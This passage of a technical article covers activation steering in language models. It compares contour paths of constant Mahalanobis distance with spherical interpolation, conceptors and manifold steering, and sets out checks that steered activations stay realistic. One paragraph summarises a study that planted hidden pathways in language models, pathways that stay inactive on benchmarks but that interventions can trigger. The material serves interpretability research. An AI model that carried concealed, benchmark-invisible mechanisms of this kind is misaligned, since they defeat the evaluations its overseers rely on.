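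The radius of an anchored path depends on the two chosen coordinates of $x_0$. If both are near zero, a full turn barely changes the activation, so we can't infer anything from a flat response by the model. The remedy is to use a different anchor or a different pair of coordinates.

### Direction of travel and spacing

Since $v_i$ and $-v_i$ are equally valid, two people can build the same ellipse and go round it in opposite directions. Flipping $v_2$ turns $t$ into $-t$, and flipping $v_1$ turns $t$ into $180° - t$. Researchers can use labelled examples, if available, to choose the sign. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, projects positive and negative examples onto the direction and flips it if the negative ones score higher on average. Without labels, any fixed rule will do, such as making the largest entry of each $v_i$ by magnitude positive. Researchers need to align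 the signs before averaging results over repeated estimates, or opposite effects may cancel.

Equal steps in angle are equal steps in whitened coordinates, but they aren't equal in ordinary distance. The speed along the mean-centred ellipse is

$$\|x'(t)\| = r\sqrt{\lambda_1\sin^2 t + \lambda_2\cos^2 t}.$$

In the worked example, the speed rises from 1.41 per radian at 0 degrees to 2.83 at 90. The first 45 degrees cover about 40% of the quarter-ellipse's length, and the halfway point by length is at about 53.5 degrees, near $(1.99, 0.39)$. If the eigenvalues were in a ratio of 400 to 1, the speed would vary by a factor of 20.

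If the model's output changes more between 80 and 90 degrees than between 0 and 10, the reason may be only that the activation moved further. Spacing the points equally by arc length removes this problem. The required angles have no elementary formula, but it is easy to compute a few thousand points, add up the distances between neighbours, and pick points at equal distances along the path. Equal angles are fine for exploring, but for claims about where the output changes fastest, I would use arc length, or at least also plot the response against it.

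### More than two components

With $k$ principal directions, there are endless curves on the ellipsoid of constant Mahalanobis distance. A simple family comes from choosing two perpendicular unit vectors $a$ and $b$ in the whitened space and setting

$$x(t) = m + r\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,(a_i\cos t + b_i\sin t)\,v_i.$$

The whitened vector has length $r$ for every $t$, so the proof is the same as before. The two-component ellipse is the case $a = (1, 0, \dots)$ and $b = (0, 1, 0, \dots)$.

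This form can join two chosen activations that lie at the same distance from the mean, provided that their offsets from the mean lie entirely in the span of the $k$ directions. A path can also rotate in one plane and then in another. The order matters if the planes share a direction. For example, rotating the first two coordinates and then the second and third generally leads to a different endpoint than the reverse order. Using more components gives more freedom but makes it harder to attribute a change in output to any one of them.

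### Tiny eigenvalues

Whitening divides each coordinate by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, which amplifies errors when $\lambda_i$ is tiny. Suppose the eigenvalues are 100 and 0.0001, and an activation's coordinate along $v_2$ is off by 0.1, perhaps because of noise or a slightly wrong mean. The standard deviation along $v_2$ is 0.01, so the whitened error is 10. Rotating by 90 degrees moves this error onto $v_1$, where the standard deviation is 10, so converting back produces a displacement of 100.

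The anchored formula divides only by the two eigenvalues it uses, so tiny eigenvalues elsewhere don't affect the path. They do affect the full Mahalanobis distance, which divides by every eigenvalue. With fewer samples than dimensions, some estimated eigenvalues are exactly zero. One solution is to keep only the leading $K$ directions, as *Mahalanonbis Distance Informed by Clustering* (2017) does.

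Another solution is to add a constant to every eigenvalue before inverting. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, set this constant in units of the average variance per dimension, which differs widely between models. The average was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it, so a constant of 1 would be far larger than the average variance in LLaMA but have almost no effect in Gemma. If the constant is $\varepsilon$, the path has to use $\sqrt{\lambda_i + \varepsilon}$ in both conversions, and it then keeps the adjusted distance fixed rather than the original one.

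Adjusting a direction for covariance doesn't necessarily make it better for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from the plain difference between two class means to a version strongly corrected by the inverse covariance. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was no more corrected than the best direction for detecting the concept, and it was generally closer to the plain difference. A contour path uses the covariance differently, to set how far to move along directions that PCA has already fixed, but the result is still a good reason to compare contour paths with simpler moves.

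### Straight moves along one component

The simplest alternative is $x_0 + s\,v_i$, where $s$ varies over a range. If $a = s/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ is the step in standard deviations, the new squared distance is $D_0^2 + 2aw_i + a^2$, which eventually grows without limit as $s$ increases or decreases.

In the worked example, moving from $(2,2)$ by one standard deviation along $v_2$ leads to $(3,1)$ and increases the distance from 1 to 1.41. The contour path keeps the distance at 1 and reaches the same $v_2$ coordinate at $(1,-1)$, but by then the $v_1$ coordinate has dropped to zero, so any change in output could come from either coordinate. I think an experiment on what one component does should include the straight move, because it changes only that component, even though the distance also changes.

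*DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool, uses straight moves of this kind. It samples 30 completions of a prompt, averages each one's activations into a single vector, and offers the top three principal components of these vectors as separate controls. The paper describes them as approximate controls, not true semantic factors. That caution seems right, because 30 vectors vary along at most 29 principal directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the weaker directions are likely to be mostly noise.

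### Spherical interpolation

Spherical interpolation joins two vectors $z_0$ and $z_1$, separated by an angle $\theta$, with

$$h(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_0 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

If the two have equal length, $h(t)$ follows the great circle between them, the shortest route on the sphere. *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann, 2017) examines its use in image generators that turn a random code into an image. The code is usually drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 in all $d$ directions, and nearly all such codes lie in a thin shell of radius about $\sqrt{d}$. The midpoint of a straight line between two independent codes is typically only $1/\sqrt{2}$ as long as they are, the same 0.71 as in the worked example, so the generator receives a code unlike those it was trained on.

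For these codes the covariance is the identity matrix, so spherical interpolation between codes of equal length *is* a contour path. For activations the two differ unless the researcher whitens first. Take the points at 45 and 135 degrees on the example ellipse, $(2.12, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, -2.12)$. Both have ordinary length 2.24 and Mahalanobis distance 1. Halfway between them, the contour path passes through $(1, -1)$, still at distance 1. Ordinary spherical interpolation passes through $(1.58, -1.58)$, at distance 1.58. (Between $(2,2)$ and $(1,-1)$ the two methods happen to agree exactly, because those endpoints lie on the axes of the ellipse. That pair would make a misleading test case.)

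Contour paths share a weakness that Kilcher and colleagues point out in great circles. A long arc can pass through codes that have little to do with either endpoint, and if the endpoints are nearly opposite, a small change in one can make the arc take a completely different route. In their experiments with faces, the straight line produced unrealistic images near its midpoint, while the great circle produced realistic faces that often didn't look like a blend of the two endpoints.

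The usual argument for treating a language model's activations as points on a sphere is that their lengths are nearly constant at a given layer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) relies on this, measuring distance by angle and restoring the original length after each edit. But Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that lengths were fairly concentrated in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models and much more spread out in Gemma.

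They also tested whether to keep the length fixed. After a strong rotation towards a concept direction, making the vector 20% longer cut perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steering task changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried. They didn't test constant Mahalanobis distance, but I think this is a reason to try several radii rather than assume a constant one is best.

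Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, keep the sphere but replace the shortest route. For a required alignment with the target direction, they choose the point $x$ on the sphere that minimises

$$(x - h)^T\,\Sigma\,(x - h), \qquad \Sigma = E[hh^T],$$

where the $h$ in the expectation ranges over reference activations. If $\Sigma$ treats all directions equally, this reduces to spherical interpolation. Otherwise it weights directions the opposite way from Mahalanobis distance. In the worked example, a step of length 1 costs 8 along $v_1$ and 2 along $v_2$, while the squared Mahalanobis lengths of the same steps are 1/8 and 1/2. Nguyen and colleagues reason that a direction with large activations carries many features that the edit could disturb. A contour path goes furthest along exactly those directions, because activations naturally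 vary most there. Both arguments are plausible, and they address different risks.

### Conceptors

A conceptor is a matrix that shrinks an activation's components according to how strongly a set of example activations uses each direction. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, compute

$$C_\alpha = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}, \qquad R = \frac{X^TX}{n},$$

where the rows of $X$ are $n$ activations from prompts that demonstrate a task. The steered activation is $\beta C_\alpha h$, with $\beta$ a scaling factor. If $R$ has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the conceptor multiplies the component along that eigenvector by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \alpha^{-2})$. An ordinary projection keeps a component entirely or deletes it; these factors lie between 0 and 1, hence "soft projection".

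With eigenvalues 8 and 2 and $\alpha = 1$, the factors are 0.89 and 0.67. With $\beta = 1$, the activation $(3,1)$ moves to $(2.44, 1.11)$, and its Mahalanobis distance falls from 1.41 to 1.11. A conceptor therefore uses the same ellipsoid as a contour path, but it pulls activations towards the ellipsoid from all over the space instead of moving one activation along the surface. The eigenvectors of $R$ may differ from the principal directions unless the activations are centred first.

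Postmus and Abreu compared conceptors with adding an average activation vector on six simple word tasks in two models. Conceptors were more accurate on every task in both models. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, conceptors produced the correct antonym 52% of the time, compared with 21% for the added vector. When both methods subtracted a mean first, the figures were 53% and 31%. These are the best results over all layers and settings, so they overstate how well both methods perform. The results show that the shape of the cloud of activations is useful for steering, but nobody has run the same comparison against a rotation in whitened coordinates.

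Varying $\alpha$ traces a path. With $\beta = 1$, the path runs from zero at small $\alpha$ to the original activation at large $\alpha$, and the high-variance components appear first.

### Spectral Integrated Gradients

Spectral Integrated Gradients also adds large components before small ones, but it does so to explain an image classifier's output. It belongs to a family of methods that do this by moving from a baseline image, usually black, to the actual image and adding up gradients along the way. For any smooth path, the pixel scores sum to the change in output between the two images, but the choice of path affects how that total is divided among the pixels.

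Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, build the path from the difference between image and baseline. They treat the difference as a matrix of pixels and write it as a sum of simple patterns $\sigma_i u_i v_i^T$, where the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the pattern's strength. With baseline $x'$, the path is

$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_i \phi_i(\alpha)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^T, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

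Each $\phi_i$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $\alpha$ goes from $s_i = (1-\omega)(1 - \sigma_i/\sigma_1)$ to $s_i + \omega$. With the paper's setting of $\omega = 0.4$, $\phi_i$ rises between $\alpha = 0$ and $0.4$ for the strongest pattern, and between $0.48$ and $0.88$ for a pattern one fifth as strong. At $\omega = 1$, all the $\phi_i$ rise together and the path is a straight line.

The resemblance to PCA is somewhat misleading. The method decomposes a single image difference, so the singular vectors describe rows and columns of pixels in that picture, and the method uses no activation covariance. The same singular value decomposition would return the principal directions if it were applied to a matrix of centred activations, one per row. The path also does not stay at a constant distance from anything.

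The method scored 0.342 on a test that adds and removes pixels in order of their scores, using the ImageNet images and a ResNet18 classifier. The straight line scored 0.159, and a path that gradually sharpens a blurred image scored 0.312. The blurred path did better on pet photographs with the same type of classifier. Kim and colleagues caution that an efficient description of the image difference doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation of the classifier. The method's advantage also seems to depend on using images, where the strong patterns tend to be large shapes. In a pilot study on text, the method came close to the straight line's performance only when $\omega$ was large, which makes the path nearly straight.

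## Checking the path against the shape of the activation distribution

Both constructions keep the Mahalanobis distance constant on any dataset, but whether the path stays among real activations depends on how those activations are distributed. The Mahalanobis distance uses only their mean and covariance, which can be the same for very different distributions.

### What a contour path assumes

A constant Mahalanobis distance is good evidence that a path is realistic only under five assumptions:

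1. The activations form a single cloud. With two separate clusters, the mean can fall in the gap between them.
2. The contours of equal density are roughly elliptical. If the cloud is shaped like a crescent or a cross, an ellipse will leave it.
3. One covariance holds for all inputs. If activations from code and from poetry vary along different directions, the pooled covariance may describe neither.
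4. The path crosses no empty regions. Even a single connected cloud can have a hole, as a ring does.
5. The components can vary independently, so that changing one doesn't require a change in another.

PCA guarantees only that the components are uncorrelated, meaning that no straight-line relationship links them. For a Gaussian, this is enough to make them independent, because the density in whitened coordinates splits into a product with one factor per coordinate:

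$$e^{-(w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots)/2} = e^{-w_1^2/2}\, e^{-w_2^2/2} \cdots$$

Other distributions needn't split this way. Suppose $w_1$ comes from a standard Gaussian, and a coin toss decides whether $w_2 = w_1$ or $w_2 = -w_1$. Each coordinate is Gaussian on its own, and their correlation is zero because the two cases cancel. The covariance is the identity matrix, so the contour path is a circle. But every data point lies on one of two diagonal lines. Rotating $(1,1)$ by 45 degrees gives $(0, 1.41)$, which is on neither line, and the circle crosses those lines at only four points.

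A contour path can keep the density constant even if the coordinates are not strictly independent. Suppose each centred activation is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random scale that all its coordinates share. The coordinates are then dependent, because large values tend to occur together. But the density still depends only on the Mahalanobis distance, so it stays constant along the path.

### High density and typical distance

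Samples from a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions have a typical distance $D$ of about 64, because $D^2$ averages 4,096. Each squared coordinate has variance 2, so $D^2$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8192} \approx 91$ and $D$ has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Nearly all samples therefore lie between 62 and 66.

A mean-centred ellipse with $r = 2$ lies far inside this shell. The density there is about $10^{889}$ times higher, but that does not make the ellipse safe. A thin shell at distance 64 has about $10^{6164}$ times the volume of an equally thin shell at distance 2, so practically all the samples are in the outer one. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but the chance of getting it is practically zero.

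The other 4,094 whitened coordinates of a point on this ellipse are zero. Averaging has removed almost everything specific to a token and its context. The gap between these points and real activations is smaller in ordinary distance, but still large. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token in Llama-3.1-8B, the first principal direction explained 2.9% of the variance. A point two standard deviations along that direction is only $\sqrt{4 \times 0.029} \approx 34\%$ as far from the mean as the root-mean-square distance of real activations.

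A check on distance from the mean needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a cutoff that rejects only large distances would accept the ellipse and even the mean itself.

### Combinations that never occur

The anchored path avoids this problem because it starts from a real activation and keeps that activation's Mahalanobis distance from the mean. But it changes two coordinates and leaves the rest fixed, and the resulting combination may never occur in real activations. Suppose one component separates English from Chinese text, and another records whether an English token starts with a capital letter. The second component averages zero in English and is always zero in Chinese, so the two are uncorrelated. If a researcher rotates the activation of a capitalised English word to the Chinese side, the result represents a Chinese token with a capital letter, even though its Mahalanobis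 distance is the same as before.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove a related result about mixing coordinates from two real activations. In their simplest case, the activations fill a disc. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point $\sqrt{2}$ radii from the centre, outside the disc. Their general proof covers most shapes, but not boxes with sides parallel to the axes. It shows that enough mixing will eventually produce a point outside the natural region, but not how often this happens or how far outside the points are.

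Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common interventions moved activations: adding a difference between means, substituting an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping learned subspaces between inputs. After each one, activations differed from natural ones by more than the baseline difference among natural activations. They caution that this doesn't invalidate the methods, since many claims still hold if the shift is in directions that don't affect later layers.

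*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that an activation altered by a random steering vector almost surely matches no prompt's activation. Exact matching is too strict a standard for any path, however. There are only countably many possible prompts, so almost every point on even an excellent continuous path will match no prompt's activation. A more useful test is whether the path's points are further from real activations than real activations are from one another.

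### Tails and vector length

*Expected Attention* (2025) examines the activations that enter the multilayer perceptrons of several language models and finds them mostly single-peaked and close to Gaussian, apart from a few extreme outliers. This gives some support to the first assumption but isn't conclusive, because the coin-toss cloud also has a single peak along each coordinate.

*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a more formal test on 5,000 image-patch vectors and 5,000 input embeddings, using the leading 128 whitened coordinates of each set. The test rejected a Gaussian shape for almost every coordinate. There was little skew, so the departures were mainly in the tails. With 5,000 samples, such a test can reject a Gaussian shape because of a fairly small departure, and symmetric heavy tails are compatible with elliptical contours. The vectors don't come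 from a language model's middle layers, so the result is only indirect evidence about those layers.

Vector length is easier to study. Aparin and Gaintseva measured its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) in seven models on ten collections of text. The table shows their averages at a layer three quarters of the way through each model.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
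|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |

The middle column is so large because it pools token positions whose typical lengths differ greatly, especially the first token. The variation also depends on the text. For the last prompt token in Gemma, it ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. In a blog post on the study, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) put the variation in the intermediate layers of Llama and Qwen at around 10–15% and conclude that activations do not lie approximately on a sphere. They attribute Gemma's much larger variation to the extra normalisation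 it applies after each module.

By these figures, a path that halves the length of a typical activation changes that length by about six standard deviations for the last prompt token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only about one in Gemma. If activations followed a zero-mean Gaussian with equal variance in $n$ directions, a variation in length of 8% would correspond to $n \approx 78$, and 53% to $n \approx 2$. Two directions seems implausibly few for a language model, so the components of each Gemma activation may instead share a scale factor that varies between inputs.

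Aparin and Gaintseva also trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The classifiers performed essentially as well after every activation was rescaled to unit length, while classifiers that used only length performed near chance. So the direction of an activation carries these concepts, and a path that changes only length probably won't change them much.

Another of their experiments gives a reason not to rely on distance alone. They moved steered activations sideways, keeping their length and their alignment with the concept fixed. Perplexity rose most steeply when the sideways direction came from PCA and least when it was random. Ranking the directions by Mahalanobis distance gives the opposite order, because a displacement of a given size is fewer standard deviations along a high-variance direction. The result fits Nguyen and colleagues' argument that edits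 along high-variance directions disturb more of what the model uses.

### Regions with their own covariance

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, replaced the single covariance with thousands. They fitted mixtures of factor analysers, which model the activations as a collection of Gaussian regions, each with its own mean $\mu_k$ and covariance

$$C_k = W_kW_k^T + \Psi.$$

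The ten columns of $W_k$ are the main directions of variation within region $k$, and $\Psi$ is a diagonal noise matrix shared by all regions. They trained 12 mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, at two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each mixture used 100 million activations.

Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National" in different contexts, while others were broad, covering a theme such as film genres. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number grew, but Llama's stayed mostly broad even with 32,000 regions. Related regions were often neighbours. Among 670 regions from the medium-sized mixtures, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three.

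This is good evidence that position in activation space is meaningful, but weaker evidence for separate clusters, because a mixture with 1,000 regions will divide up any cloud of points, even one drawn from a single Gaussian. A researcher could test the assumption of one covariance by comparing how well the mixture and a single Gaussian predict held-out activations.

A second experiment shows why the distinction between regions and variation within them matters. On tests of changing the continent, language or country that Gemma associates with an entity, the region means alone did about as well as the full mixture. On a multiple-choice task, using only the means cut accuracy from 80% to 39%. The model evidently uses both kinds of variation, and PCA on all the activations combines them:

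$$C = \sum_k \pi_k C_k + \sum_k \pi_k (\mu_k - m)(\mu_k - m)^T,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of activations in region $k$. The first sum is the average variation within regions, and the second is the variation between their means.

For example, two equally common regions with means $(5,0)$ and $(-5,0)$ and variance 1 in every direction have pooled variances of 26 and 1. A mean-centred elliptical path with $r = 1$ starts at $(5.1, 0)$, only 0.1 local standard deviations from the first region's mean. A quarter-turn later it reaches $(0, 1)$, which is 5.1 local standard deviations from either mean. The pooled Mahalanobis distance is 1 at both points, but the density is about 220,000 times lower at the second.

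An earlier and much rougher analysis suggests that even the subspace might differ from text to text. In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) pooled the vectors from all layers for one short text, computed their singular vectors, and restricted each layer's contribution to the leading $n$ directions. The model predicted the text as well as before once $n$ reached 1,886 of 4,096 dimensions. Across four texts, the overlap between subspaces was within about 1% of that expected for random subspaces of the same sizes. Two random subspaces of dimension 1,886 would share about 868 dimensions by this measure.

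The author then repeated the analysis on 1,291 texts that Llama had generated without a prompt. Even the least-used dimension appeared in about half of them, so no dimension seemed to belong to one subject. The author calls this "kind of a null result", and it warrants caution because the first text has only roughly 70 tokens. These give about 2,300 vectors across 32 layers, too few to span all 4,096 dimensions. The overlap measure also counts a weak direction as much as a strong one, and sampling noise makes weak directions look random. The analysis is therefore little evidence of whether texts share their strongest directions, which a path would normally use.

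### Layer normalisation

Some of the change in length along a path never reaches the next module, because that module usually reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. RMSNorm, which Llama uses, computes

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. As *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) explains, the first step projects every vector onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. Multiplying an activation by any positive number therefore makes no difference to what the module reads, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

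The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate, then normalises the result. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) describes the subtraction as removing the part of $x$ along the uniform vector, whose entries are all equal. According to *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024), the learned gain stretches the resulting sphere into an ellipsoid. This ellipsoid comes from the model's weights and is unrelated to the covariance ellipsoid of a contour path.

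In the worked example with eigenvalues 8 and 2, RMSNorm turns the ellipse into a circle, but points evenly spaced in $t$ become unevenly spaced. Over the first quarter of the path, the activation's direction turns by an angle $\phi$, where $\tan\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\tan t$. The first 45 degrees of the path turn the direction by 26.6 degrees, and the next 45 turn it by 63.4. If a claim depends on how quickly a module responds, it makes sense to plot the response against the angle between normalised activations as well as against $t$.

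LayerNorm would be much worse here because it removes the uniform direction, which is $v_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The ellipse would collapse to two points, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. With thousands of dimensions, LayerNorm still removes only that one direction, but it is worth checking that neither chosen principal direction is close to it.

The next module receives the same normalised input whatever the length of the residual stream vector. Length still matters because later modules add their outputs to the vector, and these outputs have a larger relative effect on a shorter one. This may be why Aparin and Gaintseva could reduce perplexity after a strong rotation by lengthening the vector.

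### Histograms and joint plots

The first check is to plot a histogram of each whitened coordinate that the path uses. Two peaks, a gap, or a narrow spike with a few points far away are signs of failure. The second is to plot a histogram of $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which for the coin-toss cloud shows half the activations at exactly zero, although the separate histograms look perfect. The third is to plot $D$ for held-out activations and mark the path's value, which immediately exposes a mean-centred ellipse.

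The next check is a scatter plot of the two coordinates with the path drawn over it. The path fails if it crosses a region with no points, or if the points form clusters, an arc or a cross that the ellipse doesn't follow. Colouring the points by language, token position or source can show that an apparently smooth cloud consists of several groups.

An anchored path needs a more specific plot, because the two coordinates have to be plausible together with the rest of $x_0$. The researcher can restrict the plot to activations that resemble the anchor, such as those from the same language and type of token. In the capital-letter example, the full scatter plot would have many points on the Chinese side, but a plot restricted to capitalised tokens would have none there.

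### Distance to the nearest real activations

Plots show only two coordinates at a time. A nearest-neighbour check can use many:

1. Divide the documents into a reference set and a held-out set, and keep the anchor's document out of the reference set. Use the same layer and exclusions for both.
2. For each held-out activation, find the distance to the nearest reference activation.
3. Do the same for each point on the path.
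4. Compare the path's distances with the 5th to 95th percentiles of the held-out distances.

A path through a gap usually produces a hump in distance above the 95th percentile, but distances below the 5th percentile can also indicate a failure. In 4,096 whitened Gaussian dimensions, two independent activations are typically about 91 apart, while a point on the ellipse with $r = 2$ is only about 64 from a typical activation. Points on the ellipse are closer to the data than real activations are to each other because the ellipse is near the centre.

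This check can also miss a bad anchored path. If the radius in the chosen plane is 2, the rotation moves the activation by at most 4, adding 16 to a typical squared distance of about 8,192. The random positions of the neighbours matter a bit more, but the total change is small. In the leading 20 coordinates, the typical squared distance is 40, so the same movement is much easier to see. The researcher should therefore repeat the check with several different numbers of leading coordinates, always including the two that the path changes.

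The held-out comparison is essential because raw distances mean little on their own. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar baseline to evaluate models trained to generate artificial activations. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the Fréchet distance between generated and real activations was 0.53 for the best model, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the distance between two real sets was 2.60, so a score has to be judged against the baseline for its own model. The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so it would not distinguish the coin-toss cloud from a round Gaussian one and is a poor substitute for nearest neighbours here.

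Passing the check doesn't show that the model processes the altered activation in its usual way. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, but an intervention could activate them and produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen then tested how well distance from natural activations identified these cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

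Across 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions, nearest-neighbour distance never scored above 0.62. On a task about gendered pronouns it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, scoring 0.82 for GPT-2 in one setting and 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B in another. The planted pathways are artificial, so these results don't show how common the problem is. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons outside their normal range. In Liu and Chen's tests on Qwen, the figure was about 30% for one restricted type of intervention on one task.

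### Local and global covariance

The last check compares the pooled covariance with the covariance near the anchor. The researcher selects a region around the anchor, either from a mixture model or by taking a few thousand similar activations, and estimates its mean and leading principal directions. The subspace score from the split-half check then measures how closely the local and global planes agree. The researcher also computes the share of local variance that lies in the plane of the path. A share near the chance level of $2/d$ means that activations like the anchor hardly vary in that plane.

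The researcher then computes the local Mahalanobis distance at each point on the path, using the nearest region if the path could reasonably pass from one to another. If a path fails, its global distance stays constant while its local distance rises well above the range of held-out activations. In the two-region example, the local distance rose from 0.1 to 5.1. The local distance is unreliable for small neighbourhoods because they contain too few activations to estimate the local covariance well.

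If only part of the path fails, the researcher can keep the part that passes. They can also rebuild the ellipse from the local mean and covariance, or use a method that follows the curve of the data. The checks are also worth running on normalised activations, because the activation at every point on a path can have a typical length and still point in a direction that real activations never take.

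## Following a curved distribution

When activations lie along an arc or a ring, a researcher can fit a curve to them and move along that curve instead of the covariance ellipse. PCA is often still useful as a first step, because the leading components can span a subspace that contains the whole curve even when the ellipse doesn't match the curve's shape.

Suppose the activations lie evenly along the upper half of a circle of radius 1. PCA recovers their plane exactly. The mean is 0.64 above the circle's centre, and the standard deviations are 0.71 horizontally and 0.31 vertically. The Mahalanobis distance from the mean ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 along the arc, so no contour path can follow it. Half a turn after starting at the top of the arc, a contour path is 0.73 away from the nearest activation.

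### The weekday circle

The best-known ring in a language model's activations comes from the days of the week. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", pairing each starting day with increments from one to seven to make 49 questions. At a late layer, they averaged the last-token activations of all questions with the same correct answer. The seven averages form a rough circle in the plane of the first two principal components, in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Wurgaft and colleagues credit earlier work, including a 2024 paper by Engels and colleagues, with finding this circle.

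How far a straight line leaves the circle depends on how far apart the two days are. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1:

| Days apart | Arc length divided by chord length | Distance of chord's midpoint from centre |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 0.22 |

Between neighbouring days, the line and the circle are never more than 0.1 apart. If the activations for a single day scatter by more than that, it hardly matters which path the researcher follows. But the line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre of the circle. Its midpoint is between 0.81 and 1.22 from every one of the seven days, so the activation there doesn't clearly represent any of them.

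A contour path follows this circle well. Evenly spaced points on a circle have the same variance in every direction, so the contour with $r = \sqrt{2}$ passes through all seven means. If the circle were stretched into an ellipse, the contour would stretch with it and still pass through them.

The components outside the plane are harder to handle. The means for the seven days can span up to six dimensions, so these components may also carry information about the day. An anchored path from a Monday activation would leave them at their Monday values, and a mean-centred ellipse would set them to their average. A curve fitted in more dimensions can change them along with the components in the plane.

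### Manifold steering

Wurgaft and colleagues call their method manifold steering. It works as follows:

1. Record the activations for every prompt in a task and keep the leading 64 principal components.
2. Average the activations that share a correct answer.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve assembled from cubic pieces, exactly through these means.
4. Choose two answers and mark 50 points between them along the curve.
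5. At each point, overwrite the 64 components of a prompt's activation, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and run the remaining layers. Do this for 16 prompts and average the outputs.
6. Compare the outputs with those the model produces without intervention.

For weekdays and months the spline closes on itself, and a point's position along it is the angle in the plane of the first two components. For letters and ages the spline is open, and position is the answer's place in the sequence. If $s(u)$ is the point on the curve at position $u$, the two kinds of path between answers at $u_0$ and $u_1$ are

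$$x_{\text{straight}}(t) = (1-t)\,s(u_0) + t\,s(u_1), \qquad x_{\text{curved}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big).$$

The straight path averages the activations, while the curved path averages their positions.

The comparison in step 6 needs a second curve, this time through output distributions. For weekdays, each distribution has eight entries, one for each day and one for everything else. Wurgaft and colleagues average the distributions for each correct answer, take square roots and fit a spline through the results. (Between square-rooted distributions, ordinary distance is proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.) They then measure how far each steered output $p$ is from the nearest distribution $q$ on this curve, using

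$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i},$$

which is zero when the two are identical. The sum over all 50 points is the path's energy, and lower energy means more natural outputs.

The table gives the average energies. The last two columns show them converted to a typical overlap $\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$ per point, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Prompts | Energy, curved | Energy, straight | Overlap, curved | Overlap, straight |
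|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Months | 84 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Letters | 48 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ages | 909 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

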